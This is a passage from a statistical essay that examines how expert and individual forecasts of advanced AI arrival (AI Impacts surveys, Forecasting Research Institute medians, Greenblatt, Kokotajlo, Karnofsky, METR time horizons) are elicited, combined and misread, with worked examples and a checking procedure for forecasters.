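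In 2019, researchers who named years saw a 50% chance within 40 years, while researchers who gave probabilities saw a 10% chance over the same period. The combined forecast for all 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, but with groups this small, the change was not statistically significant. The 14-year shift came mostly from the 22 people who gave probabilities, who had become more doubtful (p = 0.03). The forecasts of those who named years had barely moved (p = 0.86).

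### Do respondents have a distribution at all?

The gap shows that a good number of the researchers would have given a different forecast if they had received the other version. It can't show that any particular researcher was inconsistent, because different people answered each version. If they had all written down a distribution beforehand and answered from it, the wording would not have changed their forecasts. Many probably came up with their answer on the spot, influenced in part by the question.

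The survey conditions made errors in these estimates likely. The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and a third of the respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when human-level AI would arrive. Respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve that the organisers later drew through them. In 2019, Zhang and her colleagues discarded 12 sets of answers because the probabilities didn't rise with time, so they could not have come from any probability distribution.

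Part of the gap may arise because respondents who give probabilities can allow for the milestone never arriving, while those who must name a year for 90% cannot. A few seem to have tried to do so by naming extremely distant years. In 2023 the average answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years, against a median of 50 years. Perhaps most of the others assumed that the milestone would arrive.

We can use the 2023 medians to test how much this would explain. A lognormal wait with a median of 20 years and a log-spread of 0.9 roughly fits the answers of the people who named years. If there is also a 36% chance that the milestone never arrives, the chance of arrival is 14% within 10 years, 32% within 20 and 50% within 40, close to the 10%, 30% and 50% in the table. One person could therefore have given both sets of answers if they took "in what year?" to mean "in what year, if it happens?"

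However, this could explain the whole gap only if the typical researcher gives more than a one-in-three chance that machines will never do every task better than people. The only comparable figure is on a different topic. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers when AI would be able to have experiences such as pleasure or pain, and how likely it was that it never would. The median answer for "never" was 10% and the average was 29%. If researchers feel similarly about high-level machine intelligence, "never" explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

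The same study is also the best counterexample to the wording effect. Dreksler and her colleagues used both formats, fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the median dates. The answers still differed for later dates. Researchers who gave probabilities put 70% on arrival by 2100, while those who named years put 90% on it. They suspect that the named years were too early because that format had no "never" option.

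Respondents seem to have a rough belief that high-level machine intelligence is "some decades away", but no settled view on whether that means 20 years or 40. The people who named years twice, three years apart, gave similar answers, and hardly any typical answer falls in the next year or beyond a century. Given these answers, it seems too strong to say that expert opinion on these dates is undefined or unstable, so that it makes little sense to say what the experts think, a stricter view that Adamczewski mentions.

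### Which wording to trust

Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature and averaged the two. Zhang and colleagues left the question to future research.

The laboratory studies give a weak reason to prefer probabilities. Students who judged the probability of given values had far fewer misses at the extremes than students who named the values. If this carries over to AI, the later dates deserve more weight. But the students' main error was in the width of their ranges, while the question here is whether the middle of the range is too early or too late. Experienced weather forecasters also did better when they named values. The choice of years may influence answers too, since respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 may assume that something interesting happens in that period. A list of 25, 50 and 100 might have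 produced other answers.

However, AI has generally progressed faster than experts expected in recent years, which favours the forecasts of the researchers who named years. That may be luck, since a method biased towards early dates can look good in a period of rapid progress. Averaging the two groups' forecasts is reasonable given the uncertainty, though the average describes neither group's views.

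### From three answers to a curve

A respondent gives three points, and the organisers need a whole curve. They start by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of right-skewed curves for waiting times, with a shape number *k* that controls how lopsided the curve is and a scale θ that stretches it in time. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

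where Γ(*k*) is the constant that makes the total 100%. A computer tries values of *k* and θ until the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities are as small as possible.

The fitted gamma curve sometimes matches a respondent's answers very closely. For a respondent who gives the median answers from 2023 (10% by year 5, 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 50), the curve has a shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years, and it gives 10%, 50% and 88% for those years.

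But a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three points. Suppose a respondent says 10% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 100. The best gamma curve goes almost exactly through the first two points but gives more than 99.99% by year 100. That cuts the respondent's 10% chance of a wait longer than a century to less than 0.01%. This adds little to the squared error, because a miss from 90% to 100% counts the same as a miss from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski found a real respondent who said 90% by year 150 and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents.

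A gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so it leaves no probability for "never", even when a respondent thinks that is possible. Zhang and her colleagues note that this probably makes their combined curve too steep at late dates.

To combine the respondents' forecasts, Grace and her colleagues average everyone's probability for each year. Averaging the years that people name for a given probability doesn't work, because some respondents typed enormous numbers. In 2023, the average 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years away.

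Averaging probabilities has a weakness too: the result barely reflects the difference between unlikely and very unlikely. If two people say 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But that method fails on this survey because many people answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result 0%.

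Adamczewski instead uses the median probability for each year. Taking the median year for each probability gives the same curve. This forecast is more confident than the average, with lower probabilities early on and higher ones later.

The last step is to find the date when the combined curve crosses 50%. For the 2023 survey, that was 2047, the year most reports quoted. The rows below all use the same 2023 answers, with dates from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

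| How the answers become a curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, average of people | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, average of people | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, exact curves, median of people | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

"Exact curves" pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski developed them and sells software that makes them, but he found that they hardly changed the combined result. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable, and the bad ones made little difference among thousands of respondents. The choice between the average and the median matters a lot more. He says he chose the median mainly because it is convenient, and he has very low confidence that it is the better choice.

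### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

A combined curve reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Suppose half of the experts are sure the milestone will arrive in the 2030s, with every year equally likely, and the other half are just as sure about the 2080s. Each expert's 50% interval is five years wide, but the averaged curve reaches 25% in 2035 and 75% in 2085, so its 50% interval is fifty years wide.

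The averaged curve can still be the right forecast for an outsider who doesn't know which half of the experts to believe, even though it doesn't describe what any one expert thinks. The median has a different flaw. If 60% of the experts belong to the early group, the median curve reaches 100% by 2040, whatever the other 40% forecast.

The question about all occupations comes close to this example. Adamczewski found one large group of probabilities near zero and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100. Even for the year 2500, when a majority are nearly certain, the remaining doubters lower the average so much that the 80% date in the table is 2843.

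Adamczewski therefore reports the spread of opinion next to the curve. For full automation by 2048, he gives a combined chance of 20% and a range of 1% to 60%. The experts disagree even more about full automation by 2103, where the combined chance is 80% and the middle half of their estimates runs from 25% to 100%.

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from the questionnaire, since each respondent saw only one wording, but most of it can't. Among researchers asked exactly the same question in 2023, the chance they gave of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile of respondents to 75% at the 85th. The median answers to the two wordings differed by only 20 percentage points. Forecasts also varied with researchers' backgrounds. In 2016 the combined forecast was 30 years for those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years for those who took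 it in North America.

Published charts of the early waves add a third range, a 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve. The organisers calculate it by repeatedly resampling the respondents and measuring how much the average changes. The band is narrow because there are thousands of respondents. A reader who takes it for the range of expert opinion will think the experts nearly agree. According to Adamczewski, a band that held 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

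### Tasks, occupations and the latest wave

A smaller group in each wave is asked when machines will be able to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. In every wave, the date for occupations is decades later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

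| Survey | Respondents | All tasks, 50% | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The organisers published the 2024 results only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row come from a Hungarian news report on it, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). According to Portfolio, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

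The forecast for all tasks came five years closer in about 14 months, although a forecast should move later as time passes without the event. But each wave surveys different people, so part of the shift may reflect who answered. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and other forecasters had changed their dates repeatedly by then.

The organisers say it is unclear why the two milestones are so far apart. The questions do differ in their surroundings. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may bring hard cases to mind. Sarma and his co-authors offer a simpler explanation, that the occupations question requires economic deployment and not just capability. This is a mistake, because the definition tells respondents to think about feasibility for both. (They disclose that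 language models wrote most of the first draft.)

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. He combines the two questions so that nobody can pick the one that suits them. The drawback is that his combined date, 2073, answers a question that no respondent was asked.

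### Medians that come with a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 for AGI can mislead in a different way, because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so removing it lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%.

The 40% is only approximate because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Here are two imaginary panels of three experts. In each panel, the median chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and the median chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100, is 50%.

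| | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, first expert | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Panel A, second expert | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Panel A, third expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Panel B, first expert | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Panel B, second expert | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Panel B, third expert | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the real median is 25% in panel A and about 48% in panel B. To get the right answer, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two numbers and then take the median of the products.

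The shortcut is exact when the experts rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person is then in the middle each time. Real experts probably come fairly close to this, because people who are confident that AGI will arrive this century tend to expect it sooner. So 40% is a sensible estimate, and a better one than the 50% a reader gets by ignoring the condition.

The condition also depends on the panel's opinion. If AGI existed in 2050 but half of the panel denied it, the condition would not be met. The institute has had trouble with such questions before. Under *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thanked the institute for rewording an earlier result that it had presented as a plain probability. The new version says that, for 2030, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose a "rapid" progress scenario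 as the closest match to reality. This is a prediction about a vote, so an expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario and still think the scenario itself very unlikely.

The AI Impacts date for all tasks also depends on a condition that reports usually omit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives this forecast on the assumption that science continues undisrupted, but the question about all occupations doesn't include that assumption. A researcher who gives a 50% chance by 2047 under that assumption, and who sees a 10% chance that a war or another disaster stops the work first, would give only 45% without the assumption.

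## Numbers given off the cuff by AI forecasters

People who forecast AI regularly often publish their numbers in blog posts and comment threads. They choose the event and the years or percentages themselves, whereas survey respondents, who answer on the spot, have these chosen for them. Many of these forecasters have thought about AI timelines for years, but their percentiles can still change on reflection because they come from a curve that the forecaster only imagined.

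### Ryan Greenblatt's two answers

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the update in which Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier. He called their numbers reasonable and gave his own for the full automation of AI research and development (R&D): a 25th percentile of mid-2028 and a median of early 2031. He placed himself between the two men. He later wrote that "on closer examination" this was not an accurate account of his views, and that he was close to Lifland, with a somewhat earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for TED-AI. He reported no new evidence. He had mostly thought harder about what his views should be, and he remarked that they were evidently not very stable on reflection.

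Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives the considered version and separates two milestones. Full automation is reached when firing all the humans would slow AI R&D by only about 5%. An easier milestone, "AI R&D parity", is reached when a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI R&D than going back to the AI of 2020.

| | First comment | Considered version |
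|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 25% chance | by mid-2028 | by about the end of 2028 (26%) |
| Full automation, median | early 2031 | no date given, but later than parity |
| AI R&D parity, chance by end of 2028 | not mentioned | 30% |
| AI R&D parity, median | not mentioned | early 2031 |

A lognormal curve through the two numbers in Greenblatt's comment gives a 31% chance by the end of 2028. The comment therefore matches his later forecast for parity almost exactly, though he gave the numbers for a harder milestone. He doesn't say that he confused the two, but anyone who quoted the comment would have attached his dates to the wrong event.

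The error was small. If full automation has the same log-spread as parity, about 1.1, its median falls in autumn 2031, well under a year after the date in the comment. By comparison, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were four years apart at the time. But no reader could have caught the error, because 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by early 2031 make a sensible curve. Greenblatt could have caught it by estimating the median for the easier milestone, which has to come first.

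His earlier forecasts show how hard it is to remember a forecast that wasn't written down. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he gave full automation a 15% chance by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. He recalled that at the beginning of the year his probabilities for the same dates had been about 25% and 50%. Later in 2025 he reconstructed his start-of-year view again, partly from an old comment, and got a 25th percentile of July 2028 and a median of January 2032. He said his median had since moved two years later, to January 2034, but measured from his first reconstruction it had moved one year.

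Greenblatt defended this looseness in 2025. He wrote that he ought to "slide around a bunch" and be somewhat incoherent if he was updating as much as he should, and he worried that a published record would anchor him to old numbers. This is a good reason to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but a weaker justification for the April 2026 revision, when most of the change came from examining his own opinion.

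He also defends giving 26% rather than "about a quarter". He expects that he would forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%, even though he will probably change the number on further thought. A simple calculation supports this. If his stated probabilities typically lie 5 percentage points from where longer reflection would put them, rounding to the nearest 10 adds an unrelated error of about 2.9 points, which raises the typical error to √(5² + 2.9²) = 5.8 points. The rounded number looks more modest but is less accurate. Forecasters can avoid false precision by also stating how much their numbers tend to change.

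### Subtracting one median from another

People who remember only the medians will also do arithmetic with them, which can mislead. Greenblatt's median for the time between parity and TED-AI is about 1.75 years, although his medians for the two events are about 3.5 years apart.

In the earlier example of two independent stages, each with a median of 6 years, the median for the whole path was between 14 and 15 years. Subtracting the first stage's median leaves more than 8 years for the second stage, whose median is 6. The subtraction attributes the delay from both stages' long tails to the second stage alone.

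Greenblatt's gap is wider than this for two more reasons. He estimates the 1.75 years only for cases where parity arrives before 2035, and he expects an early arrival to go with fast progress afterwards. The two figures therefore describe slightly different sets of futures. Still, someone who subtracted his medians to plan for the time between the milestones would allow twice as long as he does.

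### From "30% by 2040" to a median

Sometimes a forecaster never states a median and someone else estimates one. AI Futures Project graphs Kokotajlo's median for AGI back to 2018, but that year he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on a Metaculus question, not a median. The group records this as "maybe" a median of 2070. In early 2020 he moved to 40% by 2040, which the group records as a median of perhaps 2050.

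Converting the probability of arrival by a given date into a median requires knowing the rest of the distribution. If the wait is lognormal and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm, the 30% point is 0.52σ below the median on a log scale. The median wait is then 22 × e^(0.52σ) years, where 22 is the number of years from 2018 to 2040. For the 2020 statement, the median wait is 20 × e^(0.25σ) years.

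| Log-spread | Median from "30% by 2040", said in 2018 | Median from "40% by 2040", said in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2047 | 2043 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2055 | 2046 | 9 years |
| 2 | 2081 | 2053 | 28 years |
| As recorded | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years |

Kokotajlo's 2018 statement is compatible with medians 34 years apart. Kokotajlo said nothing that favors one over the other, so the median depends on the tail assumed by the person converting the statement. The 2020 statement is compatible with medians only ten years apart, because 40% is closer to 50% and the person converting it has to assume less of the curve.

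The 2070 conversion requires a log-spread of 1.64 and the 2050 conversion requires 1.60, so whoever made them had roughly one shape in mind. But it is a strange shape to attribute to anyone, because for 2018 it implies an 8% chance of AGI by 2023 and a 10% chance that AGI takes more than 400 years. A log-spread of 1 with a 36% chance of "never" also turns "30% by 2040" into a median of 2070, but it would mean a very different opinion about the long run.

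The record also changes which event it tracks. The next entry, 2030, comes from a November 2020 remark that Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by that year, which may not be when AGI arrives. His apparent move from 2050 to 2030 within one year therefore compares a converted number with a forecast of a different event. From 2021 on, the entries mostly rest on medians he stated himself, so the problem affects only the early part of the graph, and the group's "maybe" warns readers who look below it. The safer entry for the first two years would have been the chance by 2040, which rose from 30% to 40%.

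### Holden Karnofsky's three numbers

A forecast that gives probabilities for three dates leaves less of the distribution to guess than one that gives a single date, but still leaves much of it open. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Lifland held a similar view at the time, and the AI Futures Project's graph shows his 2021 median as 2060.

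| Period | Probability | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 2036–2060 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 2060–2100 | 17% | 0.4 |
| After 2100, or never | 33% | |

Karnofsky's forecast gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the 25th percentile is about 2045. The 75th percentile is after 2100, and there may be no such date. A listener who remembers only the first two numbers and imagines a symmetrical curve will put the 90th percentile in 2084, as far after 2060 as 2036 is before it. The forecast implies only about a 60% chance of arrival by then.

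No single lognormal curve passes through all three of Karnofsky's points. One that fits the last two has a log-spread of 1.6 and a 75th percentile around 2137, but it gives 27% by 2036, much higher than "more than 10%" suggests. A lognormal curve with a log-spread of 0.6 fits all three if it is combined with a 30% chance of "never". This forecast has no 75th percentile, and its median date is about 2050 if transformative AI does arrive. Karnofsky could have held either view, or something between them, and a reader can't tell from the three numbers how much probability he gave to "never".

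### Fourteen people fill in the bins

In August 2020, a few users of an online forum tried to replace off-the-cuff numbers with whole distributions. They asked people to forecast human-level AGI by assigning probabilities to periods in Elicit, an online tool made by the research organisation Ought, which then drew the curve. The organisers overlaid the fourteen participants' curves and combined them, giving more weight to forecasts with more votes. The combined distribution had a median of June 2047, with about 30% of its probability by 2036 and a fifth after 2100.

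The drawings showed things that a median would have hidden. One participant, a specialist in hardware for large language models, believed that ordinary computers could never reach AGI but that quantum computers might in the mid-2030s. He drew a sharp peak in 2035–2037 and nothing after it, because he thought AGI would not come if quantum computers failed. His graph therefore implied that AGI was certain by 2037, although he thought it might never arrive. A friend told him to put the remaining probability after 2100, and he changed the graph.

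Another participant gave a 30% chance to a world that agrees not to build AGI until it is safe. He meant to place this probability after 2100 but found that he had placed much of it in 2080–2100. A reader also told him that 30% was far too optimistic. His second forecast gave 20% by 2035, 55% from then to 2070, 10% from 2070 to 2100 and 15% later, which puts the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles at about 2038, 2054 and 2070. A third participant gave 52% to "never", mostly because of human extinction, so his forecast had no median year.

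The way forecasters fill in the part they haven't thought about can shift their median by years. One participant estimated the chance that existing methods would lead to AGI by multiplying the probabilities of three stages, 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. He used a flat distribution for the rest, and his median was 2046. He later wrote that he would rather have used another participant's curve than a flat one. Someone then combined his scenario with that curve, putting 25% on his scenario, 60% on the other curve before 2100 and 15% on later or never. The median became 2040, six years earlier.

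The other participant used a formula for his filler. He assumed that the search for AGI, which he dated from a conference in 1956, was equally likely to be at any point in its total duration. If a process has lasted *e* years, the chance that it ends within another *r* years is then *r*/(*e* + *r*). With 64 years gone, the quartiles are 21, 64 and 192 more years. As a check, he compared the formula's 11% chance of more than 500 further years with his independent estimate of about 10%. He then mixed this distribution with a forecast of much earlier dates, a 50% interval of 2028 to 2045, for the case where existing methods suffice. His assumption is open to dispute because research effort has grown enormously since 1956, but stating it lets readers judge it.

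Two participants changed their forecasts openly in the thread, and several more did so elsewhere. This is some evidence that comparing curves helps people notice mistakes, but not that the curves became more accurate. Participants also used their own definitions of AGI, so the combined median of 2047 mixes answers to different questions.

### Medians of 4, 13 and 40 years

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) records a three-hour written discussion between three forecasters, who each estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. Each also drew a probability distribution, but Oliver Habryka, the host, warned that these graphs were very rough and not robust at either end.

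Ord emphasises that the curves overlap, but some of that overlap is better supported than the rest. If all three curves are assumed, for illustration, to be lognormal with a log-spread of 1, the area under both curves is 56% for Kokotajlo and Cotra, 57% for Cotra and Erdil, and 25% for Kokotajlo and Erdil. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's curves cross at 12.6 years, so their overlap consists of Kokotajlo's chance of a longer wait than that and Erdil's chance of a shorter one, about one in eight each. Both chances lie in the tails of the drawings, which the host told readers not to trust. Cotra's overlap with either of the others is better supported because more of it lies near the middle of the curves.

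The forecasters also explained the widths of their intervals. Companies could still make their AI systems much larger by buying more chips, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not come before this rapid growth ended. Cotra thought it more likely to come afterwards, which spread her probability over later years.

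Erdil's curve combined two scenarios. He gave a 50% chance that a model of AI progress based on computing power captured most of what mattered, in which case his forecast would look much like Cotra's. Otherwise, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He pointed out that a forecaster can't simply be "more uncertain" in that second scenario, but has to choose some typical timescale.

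Erdil's numbers imply how long the wait would be if the computing-power model fails. Cotra's curve, with a median of 13 years and a log-spread of 1, gives an 87% chance by year 40. For a half-and-half mixture to reach 50% in year 40, the other half, which covers the case where the model fails, must give only a 13% chance by then. Its median is 123 years if it has the same log-spread, 70 years if the log-spread is 0.5, and about 380 years if it is 2. So Erdil's median of 40 implies that, if the model fails, the wait will probably last the better part of a century or longer. He may well have believed that. Someone who had chosen 40 by feel might be surprised, and would then have to change the 40, the 50% or the view of what happens when the model fails.

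Erdil thought Kokotajlo left too little room for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo replied that forecasters shouldn't predict a slowdown in an established trend merely because projects run late. He conceded that he had expected AI companies to pursue the fastest route more eagerly than they had, and called this a planning fallacy on his part. He thought correcting for it added a few years to his forecast, far too little to explain the gap between his and the others'.

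### The case for estimating by eye

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight argues that forecasters don't have to calculate everything, despite slips like these. He or she compares two methods. One is to think hard and make up some numbers. The other is to think hard, build a formal model and put made-up numbers into it. Mathematical forecasts are harder to argue with, but they contain invented numbers too.

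According to dynomight, calculation helps most when somebody understands the rules of a system but the consequences are too complicated to follow in the head, as with climate models. A proper simulation of how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105 would need to include most of world politics, so a talented forecaster's intuition is probably safer. One of the models behind *AI 2027* mainly extends a single rising curve, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. dynomight thinks the mathematics adds little here, because someone who accepts that long enough tasks mean AGI is close should worry unless the curve flattens, whether or not the model has a flaw.

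Dynomight drew 50 possible futures by hand on top of the data and counted how many had crossed a given task length by each year.

| | One-month tasks | One-year tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that arrive by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

This table gives 2045 as the 90th percentile for ten-year tasks, but only 54% of the lines reach ten years by 2050. The percentiles must therefore describe only the lines that do. Counting all 50 lines, the median is between 2045 and 2050 instead of in 2037, and the 90th percentile isn't reached by 2050.

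The same error makes the 10th-percentile date for ten-year tasks earlier than the date for one-year tasks, though a rising line has to pass one year first. The 10th percentile of the 27 lines that reach ten years is about the third-earliest line, while that of the 44 lines that reach one year is between the fourth and the fifth. If the percentiles were taken over all 50 lines, both dates would come from the fifth line and be in the right order.

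These errors are in the summary, not the drawing, and they are easy to find because dynomight published the lines. The strongest argument for the method is that a drawn line commits its author to something definite that others can inspect. The lines still have sampling error. If they are independent draws from what the forecaster believes, a count of 27 out of 50 has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

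dynomight's 50 lines, each drawn to show one possible future, may not be independent samples. One reader suspected that people spread their lines evenly over everything possible, since it feels silly to draw ten nearly identical lines for a fast future. dynomight had tried to prevent this by showing only one line at a time while drawing, but accepted that the 50 lines had given too little chance to acceleration. Another reader saw no gain in turning private probabilities into lines and back again, and couldn't imagine drawing a future without having the probabilities first. dynomight finds it easier to imagine one possible future than to state the probability of reaching some level by some date. People may differ in this.

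Forecasters mix calculation with intuition. Lifland and colleagues describe how, in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive and had a computer calculate the results. The methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident because he had not done the arithmetic in his head. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

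His co-author Brendan Halstead adjusted the output by feel. His version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That seemed too confident to him, partly because the model omitted some factors, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If a lognormal curve is drawn through each pair of points, the change moves the median about half a year later, to the end of 2028, and raises the log-spread from 1.2 to 1.5. An adjustment like this is much easier to judge than a number from an imagined curve, because both versions are on record and readers can assess the change itself.

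### A procedure for checking a mental estimate

A forecaster can find most of the mistakes above in a few minutes with a table. The table won't fully correct beliefs that are too narrow to begin with, though the laboratory experiments with bins suggest that it helps.

Suppose that in January 2027 someone says, without writing anything down, that a milestone has a 25% chance of being reached by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2037.

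1. Define the milestone in a sentence, and divide the future into periods. Include one for "after 2100, or never".
2. Give each period a probability without looking at the original percentiles, and adjust until the total is 100%.
3. Add up the probabilities and read off the 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.
4. Turn each period into a yearly chance, assuming that the milestone hasn't arrived before the period starts. If the chance that it is still to come falls from *a* to *b* over *n* years, the yearly chance is 1 − (*b*/*a*)^(1/*n*).
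5. Put the table away and ask the question the other way round, by naming the years at which the chance reaches 50% and 90%. The wording of a question changes the answers of AI researchers, and it may do the same here.
6. Revise whatever looks wrong, keep the old version, and repeat the exercise some days later.

The forecaster might fill in the table like this.

| Period | Probability | Running total | Yearly chance if it hasn't happened yet |
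|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028–2029 | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 2030–2032 | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 70% | 12% |
| 2037–2046 | 10% | 80% | 4% |
| 2047–2100 | 10% | 90% | 1.3% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | 100% | |

The 25th percentile and the median match the original statement. The 75th percentile is the end of 2041, four years later than the forecaster said, and the 90th is the year 2100.

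In the last column, if the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2036, the yearly chance drops from 12% to 4% at that point. The sudden fall probably reflects how the forecaster divided the calendar, though some decline makes sense, because ten years without success would suggest that existing methods are not enough. Moving 5 percentage points from 2033–2036 to 2037–2046 makes the drop smaller, from 8.5% to 5.4%, and puts the 75th percentile in 2043.

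Suppose the forecaster, without looking at the table, names 2033 for 50% and 2060 for 90%. The first answer agrees with the table, but the second is forty years too early. The forecaster was most likely thinking only of futures in which the milestone arrives. According to the table, the milestone has arrived by about 2052 in 90% of those futures, or 81% of all futures, and 2052 is fairly close to 2060. The forecaster can then either report 2052 with the condition "if it arrives by 2100", or decide that a 10% chance of "never" was too high and lower it.

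Repeating the exercise shows the forecaster how far the numbers move when the evidence stays the same. Greenblatt reported that his numbers had shifted "a moderate amount" towards later dates in one week of thinking. If a second table puts the median in 2035 instead of 2032, the forecaster should publish the new median and mention the three-year change beside it.

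## METR's time horizons and the simulation built on them

A forecaster who doesn't trust an imagined curve can extend a measured trend instead. For AI, the usual choice is the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, charted by METR, the nonprofit whose report on Anthropic moved many forecasts in November 2026. One of the models behind *AI 2027* extends this trend to the point where AI can replace programmers. Each step from the chart to the forecast date involves percentages and intervals, and they don't all mean the same thing.

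### A success rate, not a chance of a date

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), writing a script to convert a data file takes a person 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

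The 50% in "50% time horizon" is the rate at which AI succeeds at tasks of a given length. If someone predicts that the 50% horizon will reach one month in July 2027, they are predicting that AI will then succeed at half of month-long tasks. That prediction doesn't include the probability of reaching the horizon by that date, which the forecaster might put at 10% or 90%.

METR gives each system several attempts at each of 228 tasks, then fits an S-shaped curve:

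chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The curve therefore gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 17% on a task of 167 hours, about a working month. The 17% figure is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

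On tasks near its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task.

### What the 95% interval covers

METR computes the interval around a horizon by resampling its data. A program draws task families at random from the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve and records the horizon. After thousands of rounds, METR reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

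The interval therefore estimates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same sort. It narrows when the test improves. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, one of the chart's creators said they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A week later, at the end of January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and estimated 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

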